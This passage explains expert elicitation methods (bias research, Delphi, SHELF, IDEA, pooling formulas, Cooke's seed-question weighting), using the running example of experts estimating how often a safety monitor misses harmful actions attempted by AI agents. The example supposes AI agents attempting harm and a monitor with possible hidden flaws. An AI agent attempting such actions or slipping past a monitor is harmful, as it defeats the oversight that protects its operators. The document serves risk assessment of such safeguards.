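Reversing this formula won't reliably correct every expert's answer, because people don't all err in the same way. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) point out in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability* that when people track a probability that changes over time, their estimates seem to be unbiased on average. In other settings, their judgments are too extreme. A correction fitted to one task could therefore make estimates from another worse.

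It is safer to use the median, or to average the logarithms of the estimates, so that one extreme estimate counts for less. In the example with 100 experts, the median is still 0.001%. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on psychological evidence. But neither method helps if most experts round up, as they may when the lowest option on the form is 1%.

### Anchors and reference events

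Estimates also drift towards a number people have just seen. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

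An expert judging the monitor will probably have seen at least the 0.1% upper limit from its 3,000 tests, which could pull her estimate up, and the developer's target of 0.001%, which could pull it down. As a precaution, she can write down her own estimate before she sees the target. She will still need the test results, which are evidence as well as an anchor, but she can look at the raw count before anyone converts it into a limit.

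Reference events are also anchors, but they are useful if they bring people closer to the truth. Karger tried one on Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer. She first put the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more deadly and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method helps on average.

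In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes. They told some participants that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The second group gave lower estimates. Participants generally overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as stroke, so a lower reference figure makes estimates more accurate for rare causes and less accurate for common ones.

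Whoever picks the reference events can therefore influence the answer, and there is no agreed set for AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that starting probabilities of human extinction from advanced AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how past cases and analogies were used. An analyst could ask whether a miss by the monitor is more or less likely than each of a set of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million so that no part of the range looks like the expected answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed such comparisons. Karger said in 2024 that some ways of asking were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others in an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, but it had only a few hundred participants at that point.

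Another common suggestion is to ask experts for frequencies, such as "how many attempts out of 10,000". Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians gave lower estimates on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. But *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100" such patients would be violent than when they read "20% likely". So if an expert gives a frequency and an assistant turns it into a percentage for the manager, the manager may worry less than the expert intended.

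### Lists, groupings and stories

An expert who has to judge how likely a monitor is to fail will usually think of ways it could fail, and her estimate can depend heavily on which ones she is shown. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this effect in 1978 by asking people what share of car starting failures each cause accounts for. People who saw a full list of causes gave 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a list that left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so those causes now belonged under "other". To match the first group's answers, the share for "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also gave too small a share to the causes missing from their list.

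Tversky and Derek Koehler based their 1994 support theory on such results. In this theory, people judge a description of an event, not the event itself, and a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. They asked students how likely a randomly chosen death was to be from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%.

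A short list of possible failures makes a safeguard look better than it is, and a long one can make it look worse. Suppose an expert estimates the probability of 20 separate ways a monitor could fail, and never writes less than 0.1% for any of them. The total will be at least about 2%, whatever she thinks of the monitor as a whole. But longer lists don't always raise the estimate. In 2023 Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found that people thought an outcome less likely after learning the small probabilities of the separate routes to it, even when they also knew the total. So an expert who reads "0.01%" beside each item may be reassured.

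The remedy is to ask the expert for the total and the parts separately, then have them explain any gap between the two. This exposes the inconsistency but doesn't show which figure is right.

The way possible answers are grouped affects people's estimates even when no possibility is left out. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) asked people how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. The median answer was 30% when the wording drew attention to two possibilities, that Sunday would be hotter than every other day or that it would not. The median was 15% when the wording drew attention to the seven days that could be the hottest. Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little.

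For the monitor, a form might offer four intervals for the miss probability: below 0.01%, 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. An expert who gave each interval an equal share would put a 25% chance on a miss probability above 1%. If the intervals were instead below 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%, the same approach would put that chance at 75%. Fox and Clemen found that the bias toward equal shares was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but that even leading decision analysts showed it. An analyst can compare the results from two sets of intervals, or ask for quantiles, which require no intervals.

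A related error is to judge a scenario more likely because it is more detailed. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the first covers a suspension for any reason. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension.

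No forecaster contradicted himself, because each group saw only one of the events. Reading about Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, for the same reason that people gave too low a probability to "all other problems" with the car. Similarly, an expert who reads a vivid account of how a safeguard's miss could lead to disaster might give that scenario a higher probability than they would give a miss of any kind.

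Good evidence supports asking about frequencies instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because that group is part of the first. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% of people made this mistake. But 100 men are easier to picture than 100,000 attempts to evade a monitor, so the benefit may be smaller for very rare events.

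### Ranges that are too narrow

An expert can avoid all these errors in her best estimate and still be far too sure of it. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, the ranges typically contain it only about half the time. To test whether expertise helps, they gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so the experts were about as overconfident as the novices. In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident.

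The effect on a miss probability can be large, because the possible values span several powers of ten. The expert's 90% range for the monitor, for example, ran from 0.005% to 0.5%, with a median of 0.05%. If such ranges contain the truth only half the time, and the truth is otherwise equally likely to fall above or below them, there is a 25% chance that the miss probability is above 0.5%, not the 5% she intended. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a true 90% range would run from about 0.0002% to 14%. The median would still be 0.05%, but a manager could no longer rule out that the monitor misses one attempt in ten.

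Practice seems to help somewhat. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1982 study of professional auditors, whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the truth 93% of the time. The researchers had given the auditors detailed training and chances to revise their answers, so it is hard to say how much their expertise contributed. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested a shorter course on 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced their overconfidence. Football results arrive every week and are rarely very improbable, so the study can't show whether the training would help with a miss probability of one in 100,000. An analyst can tell whether an expert is overconfident only by comparing her answers with the truth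 on questions where the truth is known.

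## How is a formal elicitation run, and how are the answers combined?

Much of the work in a formal elicitation comes before anyone gives a number. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for collecting the answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say that expert judgment should not replace data that someone could collect, and that the people running the process should preferably have no stake in the decision. Before experts estimate how likely a monitor is to fail, its developer should therefore finish all feasible tests, then let people outside the team that built it run the elicitation.

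### Choosing the experts

Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite research that found no correlation between people's credentials, or their colleagues' recommendations, and the quality of their judgments about uncertain facts. They advise recruiting people with varied knowledge and backgrounds, because each expert sees only part of the problem. One extreme answer can dominate the average when there are fewer than five experts, and each additional person beyond about 12 adds very little.

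The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends that organisers begin choosing experts by listing the kinds of knowledge the question requires. They then ask the first people they find to suggest others, including "counter-experts" who hold opposing views. A panel for the monitor might include someone who builds monitors, someone who tests them, an engineer who runs AI agents every day and a reliability specialist from another industry. If the experts are going to meet, *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another member. People who won't change their minds can send their opinions in writing.

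### Writing a question with only one reading

EFSA wants experts to estimate something that is observable in principle and, if possible, familiar to them. "Does the monitor work?" fails the first condition because nobody could check the answer. In EFSA's hypothetical example, the organisers need the growth rate of a bacterium in imported food for a risk model, but the experts handle food and are used to thinking about levels of contamination. So the organisers ask them to imagine a consignment that crosses the border with 100 units of bacteria per gram, and to estimate the level when it reaches the end user. The organisers then divide the answer by 100 to get the number for the model.

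For the monitor, an obvious improvement is to ask for the probability that it misses a harmful action. But one expert may think of staged actions and another of real ones. One may count an alarm that sounds an hour late as a catch, and another may give the chance of any miss in a whole year. A better version would be:

> Suppose that in 2027, agents of the current version attempt one million harmful actions, as defined in the attached list, while doing the developer's ordinary work. The current version of the monitor reviews these actions. Investigators later examine complete records of what the agents did. In how many of the million cases will they find that the monitor raised no alarm, for whatever reason, before the action took effect?

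The question has an answer in principle, even though nobody will ever carry out this investigation. The large number also lets an expert give a small probability as a whole number, since 1 in 100,000 is ten misses in a million and 1 in 10,000 is a hundred.

Asking about a million attempts also reduces the effect of chance. In EFSA's example, the experts were unsure partly because journeys and temperatures vary between consignments, and partly because nobody knew exactly how the bacterium grows. A question about one consignment combines these two sources of uncertainty. EFSA's imaginary organisers considered separating them by asking what level only 5% of consignments would exceed, but rejected that question as too complex. For the monitor, asking about a large number of attempts is a simpler way to separate them. If the monitor's miss probability is 0.1% and misses are independent, the number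 of misses will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. An expert who gives a much wider range must be unsure of the miss probability itself.

The question doesn't cover how often agents attempt harm, so the manager needs a second question for that. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft for ambiguity. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation in clinical trials, warns that experts who answer remotely may misinterpret the task or the evidence, which can cause large disagreements unrelated to the facts.

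### Evidence, training and first estimates

Protocols differ on when experts should see the evidence. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts receive a dossier before they meet and can add to it, so that they don't rely only on what comes to mind. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background material until experts have made their first estimates, because they may anchor on the numbers in it. Experts assessing the monitor need the raw test record from the start, but they can see other people's estimates after making their own.

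Experts also need practice answering such questions. When EFSA first tried a probabilistic version of the Delphi method, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, but their answers showed that they had either not read them or not fully understood them. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no formal study showing that training improves judgments in these protocols, though a practice question should at least expose such misunderstandings.

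Each expert then gives a first estimate and her reasons in private. If she heard a senior colleague's number first, she might move towards it, and nobody would know what she had thought before.

### Delphi

The Delphi method keeps experts apart throughout. They answer a questionnaire, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the group's answers. The experts may then revise their answers, and the facilitator may repeat the cycle. In the classic form, the rounds continue until the group reaches a consensus, but Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found no settled definition of consensus. Studies have used anything from 51% to 80% agreement. EFSA's version stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the final answers by formula.

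Anonymity protects junior experts from pressure and lets large panels take part from anywhere. But people may move towards the middle just because they have seen where it is. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite reviews in which answers converged over the rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. They conclude that the summaries should include the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. If three experts assessing the monitor say "about 1 in 10,000" and a fourth says "1 in 10", a summary with only the numbers gives the fourth a motive to retreat without showing the others why the fourth disagreed.

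### SHELF

In SHELF, the experts meet under a trained facilitator, usually for a day. Anthony O'Hagan, one of the method's developers, wrote *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, which describes a 2014 workshop. Five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people in Britain aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

Each expert first writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The facilitator asks them to imagine being told that the true value lies just outside this range. If they wouldn't suspect a mistake, the range is too narrow. Each expert then gives a median, which they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and splits the range on each side of it into two parts they consider equally likely.

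SHELF avoids asking for 5% and 95% quantiles because people seem unable to tell such high levels of confidence apart. O'Hagan asked people on his courses how long a taxi driver should allow for a drive to Heathrow that usually takes 33 minutes. The average answer was about 90 minutes whether he first asked for a time they were 95% confident would be enough or one they were "almost sure" would be enough.

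Next, the facilitator reveals all the estimates and the experts discuss why they differ. The experts then decide together what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing their estimates and hearing the discussion, though their own views may still differ. The facilitator picks three values and asks what probability this observer would give to the true value being above or below each one. Software fits a curve to the answers, and the experts check that the curve's other implications seem reasonable.

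O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts have always managed to agree on the observer's view. This helps a manager who needs one answer, but the group may agree too easily. In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a 20% probability to a change above 4%, although all but one of the experts had individually given it at least 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had their reasons, but the written record omits them, so a reader can't tell whether the discussion produced a good argument or the dissenters just gave in.

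### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research the question and answer it privately. They then see a graph of everyone's answers under code names and discuss the differences, in person or online. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates by formula. The experts can argue with one another, as in SHELF, but they don't have to reach a joint answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adopts the protocol for estimating the risk of cyber attacks that use AI.

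For quantities, IDEA uses a four-step question. For the monitor, it would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest number of the million attempts that the monitor could miss?
2. Realistically, what is the highest number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The limits come before the best guess so that the expert considers how the number could be very low or very high before she settles on a value. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst then adjusted their ranges to a common one. The adjustment uses the lowest value L, the highest U, the best guess B, the expert's confidence C and the common level S:

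New lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

New upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

This formula can produce a negative lower limit when the estimates are close to zero. Suppose an expert gives a lowest estimate of 10 misses, a highest of 2,000 and a best guess of 100, with 60% confidence in the range, and the analyst wants a 90% range. The new upper limit is 2,950 misses, but the lower limit is −35. Hemming and colleagues would cut it off at zero. They use the adjusted ranges mainly to help experts compare answers during the discussion, and found that other methods made little difference to the graphs. But the answers about the monitor may span several powers of ten, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. The range then runs from about 3 to 8,900 misses, with an upper limit about three times as high as before.

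For a one-off event, such as whether the monitor will miss anything in 2027, IDEA drops the fourth step, because many people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability. The expert gives only a lowest, a highest and a best probability.

### Do the protocols work?

Nobody knows which protocol is the most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and ask them many questions whose answers later became known. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no comparison large enough to settle this.

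*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports a small initial test. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions whose answers the researchers knew, first separately and then as a SHELF group. The researchers also combined the experts' separate distributions by simple averaging and by performance weighting, which favours experts with better scores on other questions. On a logarithmic score, where lower was better, SHELF got 34.9, performance weighting 36.3, simple averaging 37.3, and the individual experts between 40.2 and 48.5. Performance weighting had the most accurate central estimates.

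The SHELF group had the advantage of answering the questions a second time, and some of its gain may also have come from clearing up a misunderstanding. On the four questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000, one expert's first answers were far from the others', but the experts' views moved closer when they talked. A formula applied to the first answers would have averaged in the possible mistake. The result is still useful for the monitor, because the question about it uses a similar scale.

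The evidence for IDEA comes from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants using the protocol answered 155 questions about world events. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found that most participants became more accurate after discussion. But no comparison group gave a second estimate without discussion, so reconsidering the question may have been enough to improve accuracy. Participants who commented more also had better scores, perhaps only because they were more diligent. Participants became more confident after discussion too, but their confidence had little relation to their accuracy.

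Evidence on question format favours quantiles over ready-made intervals. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates in both formats. People's accuracy on the first and last tests correlated at 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for intervals. Quantiles were therefore better for identifying good forecasters, though this doesn't prove that they make forecasts more accurate. Some people gave quantiles in the wrong order, such as a 25% value higher than their 50% value, but a form can reject such answers automatically.

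The choice can't be based on accuracy, so it depends on what the manager needs. Soares and colleagues suggest SHELF where evidence is scarce and experts have to reason together, but warn that a consensus may make the final range artificially narrow. The manager probably wants to know whether any expert, after hearing the others' arguments, still thinks the monitor could miss one attempt in ten. That favours IDEA, where experts give their second estimates privately, or a SHELF workshop that also records each expert's final view.

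Whichever protocol they use, the organisers should publish the exact question, the evidence, each expert's estimates and reasons, and the method of combining the estimates. Many don't. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 submissions by drug and device companies to the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund. Of these, 23 used expert opinion, but only four gave specific details of the method.

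### Three ways to combine the answers

Suppose four experts give best guesses for the monitor's miss probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The mean is about 2.5%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 0.055%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds and multiplies them, takes the nth root for n experts, and converts the result back into a probability:

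o = p/(1 − p)

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds/(1 + pooled odds)

This gives 0.058%. With 1,000 harmful attempts a year, the mean implies about 25 misses a year on average, and the other two methods imply roughly one every two years.

The choice of method matters so much only because the probabilities are small. If the experts had said 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, all three methods would give about 45%. Small probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand, and then the mean depends almost entirely on the largest. Here, the expert who said 1 in 10 accounts for 99% of the sum. If the other three had said zero, the mean would still be 2.5%.

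The mean follows from the rules of probability if the manager assumes that exactly one of the four experts is right and that each is equally likely to be the one. The chance of a miss on the next attempt is then the mean of their four probabilities. The mean also gives the right expected number of misses, which the manager needs to weigh the cost of another layer of protection. But if one expert misplaces a decimal point and gives a probability that is far too high, the mean still treats that answer as having a one-in-four chance of being right.

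The median resists such mistakes, as in the earlier example of the misread question. But it would also stay the same if the highest estimate fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 500, so it discards most of what that expert knows. In a small panel, it also depends heavily on who takes part. The median of the other three estimates is 0.1% without the most optimistic expert and 0.01% without the most pessimistic one.

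The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members all see roughly the same truth but misjudge the odds by random factors, because odds ten times too high cancel odds ten times too low. If all four experts learn something that doubles their odds of a miss, the pooled odds double too. The analyst therefore gets the same result by applying the evidence to each expert's odds or to the pooled odds, which isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean of their probabilities.

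Taking the geometric mean of odds gives the same miss probability whether we start from the odds of a miss or the odds of a catch. With probabilities, the two calculations disagree. The geometric mean of the four probabilities of a miss is 0.056%, but the geometric mean of the corresponding probabilities of a catch is 97.4%, which implies a miss probability of 2.6%.

The method's weakness is its sensitivity to extremely low estimates. If the most optimistic expert said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 100,000, the pooled figure would fall tenfold, while the mean and median would hardly change. If she said zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever the others said. Williams, Wilson and Wilson describe the same effect when analysts multiply whole probability distributions together. Superforecasters sometimes answer zero, so the analyst has to check every zero with the expert who gave it before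 pooling the answers.

The analyst also has to decide whether to combine the experts' probabilities per attempt or for the whole year. Over a year of 1,000 independent attempts, the four experts' estimates imply chances of about 1%, 10%, 63% and nearly 100% that the monitor misses at least one. The mean of these is 43%. Putting the mean per-attempt miss probability of 2.5% into the yearly formula instead would wrongly give near certainty, because a single average can't replace the range of estimates over a whole year. With the geometric mean of odds, putting the pooled per-attempt probability of 0.058% into the formula gives 44%, but pooling the four yearly chances gives near certainty, because the fourth expert's odds of a miss during the year are extremely high. For the yearly risk, it is safer to work out each expert's yearly chance and take the arithmetic mean.

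### Combining ranges

Experts' ranges raise the same problem. IDEA usually averages the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 1 to 10 misses per million and another gives 10,000 to 100,000. Averaging the limits gives about 5,000 to 50,000, which leaves out everything the first expert thought plausible. Averaging the logarithms of the limits gives 100 to 1,000, which both experts thought very unlikely.

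The alternative is to turn each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and average those. The result has two humps, one for each expert. Williams, Wilson and Wilson object that such a shape can be implausible as one person's belief, and for their medical test it probably was. It makes sense for the monitor, because the miss probability may be very low or very high depending on whether the monitor has a hidden flaw. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that two large analyses, covering 73 elicitations, found that averaging the limits performed poorly compared with averaging distributions. They still recommended averaging the limits because it is simpler, pending more research, but simplicity is not a good enough reason when the answers are this far apart.

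### When one estimate is much higher than the rest

In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16, although all the others were 0.5 or less. After discussion, three experts revised their answers, including the one with the high estimate, and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Hemming and colleagues advise groups to ask why an expert gave an outlying estimate, and to delete it only if it is clearly and uncontroversially wrong.

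The expert who gave the monitor a miss probability of 1 in 10 needs to explain her estimate, because the monitor caught 3,000 staged actions in a row. A monitor that missed a tenth of staged actions would have had practically no chance of doing that. Either she thinks real attempts differ from the staged ones, or she has made a mistake.

She may have answered a different question. If she thinks the miss probability is 0.1% but gave the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts, her answer would be 9.5%, or about 1 in 10. Once she notices, she will change it to 1 in 1,000. Or she may know that a fifth of the harmful attempts in real use will come from a kind of work that the testers never staged, and expect the monitor to miss half of those. The other experts can check the developer's records to see how much of the agent's work is of that kind, and they can question her estimate of a half.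 If she convinces them, they might revise their estimates to 1%, 2% and 5%.

| Experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2.5% | 0.055% | 0.058% |
| She corrects a misreading | 0.053% | 0.055% | 0.018% |
| She convinces the others | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

In both cases, the three methods give much closer results after the discussion, so finding out why she disagrees matters more than choosing the best formula. A high estimate is informative when the expert can give a specific, relevant reason that the others had not considered. It deserves less weight if she can only say that AI is unpredictable, since the others presumably knew that.

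Sometimes she will have a reason but fail to persuade anyone. The median and the geometric mean of odds then come close to ignoring her estimate. If the manager gives her only a 5% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the others, the chance of a miss on the next attempt is about 0.5%, nine times the median. To get down to 0.06%, he would have to give her about a 1 in 400 chance of being right. Few people could justify so much confidence that a well-informed colleague is wrong. The median is a sensible safeguard against slips in the first round, but once discussion has removed them, it is better to report a mean alongside the individual estimates. The mean can be weighted if the manager has grounds for trusting some experts more than others.

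He shouldn't just count how many experts agree, though. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that IDEA's usual method of combining answers assumes that the experts judge independently. If the three optimists all rely on the same 3,000 tests, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three. In the study by Williams, Wilson and Wilson, two of the three specialists tended to err in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.68 between their errors.

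Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue that when an expert disagrees with the rest of the group, her past accuracy on similar questions is the best guide to whether to heed her, better than her peers' opinion. But few experts on AI safeguards have a record of accuracy on similar questions, so the organisers would have to create one.

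## Can seed questions show whose probabilities to trust?

Organisers can build a track record for each expert by asking seed questions, which are questions from the expert's own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, based a method on them for scoring experts and combining their answers. He named it the Classical Model after classical hypothesis testing, because it tests an expert's probabilities against data, as one would a hypothesis. Analysts have since used it to assess volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the behaviour of ice sheets.

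Each expert typically answers about ten seed questions as well as the target questions, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every quantity. For the monitor, the target question is how many of a million harmful attempts it would miss. Nobody can look that up, but the analyst can check how well an expert's ranges fit the known answers to the seed questions.

### Scoring calibration

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, to which she implicitly gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The table shows how many of ten true values should fall in each bin on average, and how many did for two hypothetical experts.

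| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The analyst compares s, the share of true values in each bin, with p, the share that should be there. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula, in which N is the number of seeds and an empty bin counts as zero:

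2N·I(s;p) = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The result is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For Expert A, it is 20 × (0.2773 − 0.0471 − 0.1216 + 0.0693), or about 3.56. For Expert B, it is 21.1.

The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is accurate when there are many independent seeds. Expert A scores 0.31 and Expert B about 0.0001. Higher is better, but with ten seeds the highest possible score is 0.83, from counts of (1, 4, 4, 1).

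A calibrated expert has three or more true values outside her 90% ranges only 7% of the time. The score is higher, at 0.31, because the test covers any kind of mismatch across the four bins, including medians that are usually too high or too low, so a modest excess of values outside the ranges counts for less.

### Scoring information

Someone who gave absurdly wide ranges around sensible medians could catch all ten true values and still score 0.55 for calibration. The Classical Model therefore also scores informativeness. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's quantiles, then extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this interval that the expert's four bins cover, her information on that seed is

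p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Her information score is the average over all the seeds, and narrower ranges raise it. If the answers span several powers of ten, as miss probabilities do, the analyst can measure the interval on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the interval for one seed question runs from 0 to 100. Expert A gives quantiles of 25, 50 and 75, so each of her bins covers a quarter of the interval and her information is 0.37. Expert B gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, and her information is 1.15.

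### Weights and the cut-off

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. If A and B are equally informative on the other seeds, this product is about 0.115 for A and about 0.0001 for B, so A gets 99.9% of the weight. B is three times as informative, but her calibration score is 3,000 times lower. Gaps like these are typical. In their 2018 review of the method, Colson and Cooke note that information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten.

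The analyst also sets a cut-off and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below it. To choose the cut-off, she tries different values. For each value, she takes the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. She keeps the cut-off whose average has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

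Colson and Cooke describe a 2012 study in which nine experts estimated how much invasive species carried by ships had harmed fishing and other uses of the Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions asked for figures that official reports would later publish, such as the weight of the commercial catch. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. Only two experts passed the cut-off. They scored 0.45 and 0.10 and received weights of 65% and 35%. Their weighted combination scored 0.93, while a combination that gave all nine experts equal weight scored 0.04. The two combinations gave similar medians, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

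The cut-off could change the estimate for the monitor. The four experts in the earlier example gave miss probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with a mean of about 2.5%. If the cut-off removed the expert who said 1 in 10 and the others shared the weight equally, the mean would fall to 0.037%. If it removed the other three instead, the estimate would be 10%. The cut-off often leaves a single expert, as it did in 13 or 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, depending on the version of the weights.

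### How experts have scored

Those 33 studies took place between 2006 and March 2015. Of about 320 experts, all established in their fields, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001, the level of Expert B. In about a fifth of the studies nobody scored above 0.05, but in about two-thirds at least two people did.

Asking the experts which of them is best would be simpler than using seed questions. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this with 123 experts in medicine, ecology and related fields at six workshops. Before answering five to ten questions from their field, the experts rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do. They largely agreed about who would do well. Their self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94,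 even at workshops where most people had only just heard one another's one-minute introductions.

The ratings were a poor guide to performance. If higher-rated experts reliably made smaller errors, ratings and errors would have a strong negative correlation. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the groups discussed the questions and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, and none was statistically significant. Reputation may have some value, since the groups were small and five of the six correlations were negative after discussion, but it is far too weak a guide to determine how much weight each expert's estimates should get.

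Burgman and colleagues measured how close people's best guesses were to the truth, not calibration. But Colson and Cooke cite a 2013 study in which experts' rankings of one another also poorly matched their performance scores. Weights based on scientific citations did no better, and could produce combinations with unacceptably low calibration.

### Does weighting help on new questions?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weighting with equal weighting in the same 33 studies. On the seed questions, performance weighting had the higher product of calibration and information in all but one study, typically by a factor of 3.4. This is a weak test because the same questions were used to set the weights.

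A better test would use the target questions, but their answers seldom become known. Analysts later observed the answers in only two of the 45 studies done before 2006. Colson and Cooke therefore split the seeds, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to test the result. They averaged over every possible split, of which there are 45 with ten seeds. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if neither method were better. The typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.4.

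The gain came from narrower ranges. Performance weighting gave combinations about twice as informative as equal weighting, but their calibration scores on the held-back questions were only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke call this loss an "out-of-sample penalty". Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found the same pattern after the database had grown to 49 studies and 530 experts. Performance weighting did better in 42 of the studies, although its average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. They consider the loss modest and more than offset by the extra information.

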